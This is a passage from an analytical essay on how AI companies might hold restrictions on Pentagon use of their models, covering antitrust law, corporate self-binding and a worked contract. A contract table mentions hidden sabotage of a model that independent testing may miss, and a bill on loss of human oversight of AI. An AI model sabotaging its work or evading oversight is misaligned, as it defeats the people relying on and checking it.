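The offer would not have satisfied Anthropic at first. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's original deal did not explicitly forbid collecting Americans' publicly available information, a prohibition Anthropic considered crucial to preventing mass surveillance. The March 2 amendment dealt with purchased data. Google's later contract reportedly gave it less control over its filters than OpenAI had, so either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist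 on them.

A contract clause could turn OpenAI's request into a right. If the government gave one supplier a stronger protection, every supplier with the clause would get it too. The government could then no longer win over the first company with a private favor, but it would also become more reluctant to grant any protection. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can accept one company's ban on a use and turn to another company's model. It would lose that use entirely if the ban extended to all eight.

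Suppliers could instead agree on common minimum terms, such as a ban on domestic surveillance and a fixed notice period, so that officials could not bargain them away one company at a time. But a company with stricter terms might come under pressure to settle for the minimum, and a company that wants no restrictions has no reason to join. OpenAI says the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, where suppliers might discuss such terms.

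Joint court briefs are easier to organize. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute, the technology group Chamber of Progress and two free-speech organizations supported Anthropic in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). If such briefs help a punished company win, they reduce the risk for the next company that refuses. But they do not stop anyone from taking over the punished company's work, and these groups had no AI models to withhold.

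### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits and harms to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se," regardless of any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company acting alone is at little risk because Section 1 requires an agreement.

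The Washington lawyers got their raise, but the Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se. They had argued that better pay would improve the defense of poor people, and that they were trying to influence the government. The Court distinguished an earlier civil rights boycott, which the First Amendment protected, because the lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves.

AI companies that jointly refused to support domestic surveillance would have a better argument, since they would not be asking for more money. But they would still be competitors agreeing on the terms of a sale, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. The rule is useful here because suppliers could otherwise use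 safety as a pretext for overcharging taxpayers.

Even public statements can create legal trouble. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no leaked documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." These are only allegations, and the suit is not about Pentagon contracts, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to object if its chief executive wants to announce, "We will refuse if our rivals do." Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, so lobbying together for legal limits on military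 AI looks safer.

Companies have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in late 2024. The acting head of the department's antitrust division has since called replacing them "key to promoting certainty," according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect good-faith cooperation on six kinds of AI security risk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says the six include theft by hostile countries, help with building biological and other weapons, and a serious loss of human ability to oversee AI. Companies could coordinate delays to a model's release if they told the Justice Department first. The list does not include domestic surveillance by the American government, so the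 bill would probably not protect companies that jointly refused to support such surveillance.

The administration seems unlikely to support a broader exemption. In September, the FTC's chair doubted the sincerity of AI companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for safety cooperation, though many wanted guidance. One suggested using a standard-setting organization. It could publish a model contract that each company could adopt or ignore, which would be less risky than a joint promise to refuse. Another expert warned that industries have often used safety standards to limit competition.

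### Can a company bind itself?

A company can also try to make its refusal more believable. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This form allows a company to refuse a valuable contract but does not require it to, and the two companies gave the Pentagon different answers. Anthropic's trust can protect leaders from shareholders who oppose a refusal, but if the leaders want to yield, the trust may not be able to replace directors before the company signs.

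Published principles are often too vague to settle a particular case. OpenAI's charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power," and Miles Brundage, quoted by thezvi, argued that the promise gave OpenAI a reason to defend Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, but it also took on classified work.

Anthropic's record shows the limits of formal governance. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally but kept its two restrictions on military use. It had the same legal form and the same trust for both decisions, so neither can explain the difference. The pause pledge was the company's own policy, which it could change, but dropping the restrictions would have meant giving in to a public threat.

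Thezvi thought Anthropic might lose a large share of its employees if it yielded. Understanding AI also pointed to pressure from staff. Prediction markets put the chance that Anthropic would comply at only 14%, so outsiders believed it would refuse, and the government punished it anyway. A credible refusal may not deter officials who want to make an example of a company.

A company could make its restrictions harder to drop by requiring the trust's approval and 90 days' public notice. Its leaders could then truthfully say that they had no power to meet a three-day deadline like Hegseth's. But like a boycott of firms that yield, this could backfire by leading the middle firm to keep its restrictions and stay out of government work. The commitment helps the firm remain in government work only if officials respond by making fewer demands.

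### A worked contract

Suppose a supplier offers the Pentagon a model for classified intelligence work on these terms:

| Term | Fear it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous weapons | The supplier's fear of helping with either use | Who decides unclear cases, and how the supplier learns of a violation |
| Fixed delivery of each version | The Pentagon's fear of a remote shutdown or a secret change | Whether the supplier will provide the next version |
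| Independent testing of each version | Both sides' fear of an unreliable model or an unfair test | Rare failures and well-hidden sabotage |
| A paid twelve-month transition after either side ends the contract | The Pentagon's fear of losing the model suddenly | Whether the replacement will be as good |

In the second year, the Pentagon asks to use the model to track Americans through purchased location data. The supplier refuses, and the Pentagon gives notice. For the next twelve months, the Pentagon keeps using the model for all permitted work while it tests a replacement. The supplier provides security fixes, and the independent evaluator checks each one. At the end, the Pentagon deletes its copy.

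The payments also make refusing less costly for the supplier. In the entry model, a firm loses 10 when its contract ends and another 50 if the government attacks its other business. Suppose the transition payments recover 6 of the 10. If the demand is certain and *q* is the chance of an attack, a strict firm with a margin of 20 expects:

20 − (4 + 50*q*) = 16 − 50*q*

With the payments, the firm enters if *q* is below 32%, compared with 20% without them. The contract therefore makes the firm more willing to risk punishment, but cannot prevent it.

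It also cannot settle who should decide how the military uses AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by thezvi, said the Pentagon's principle was that only the Constitution and American law should limit its use of technology. A supplier that keeps any restriction beyond the law violates that principle, however reliable its model is. Hegseth's memorandum would have to change before the Pentagon could sign this contract. Even then, a rival could offer the same delivery, testing and transition terms with no restrictions. The Pentagon would then have little reason to choose the stricter supplier unless that supplier's model were clearly better.
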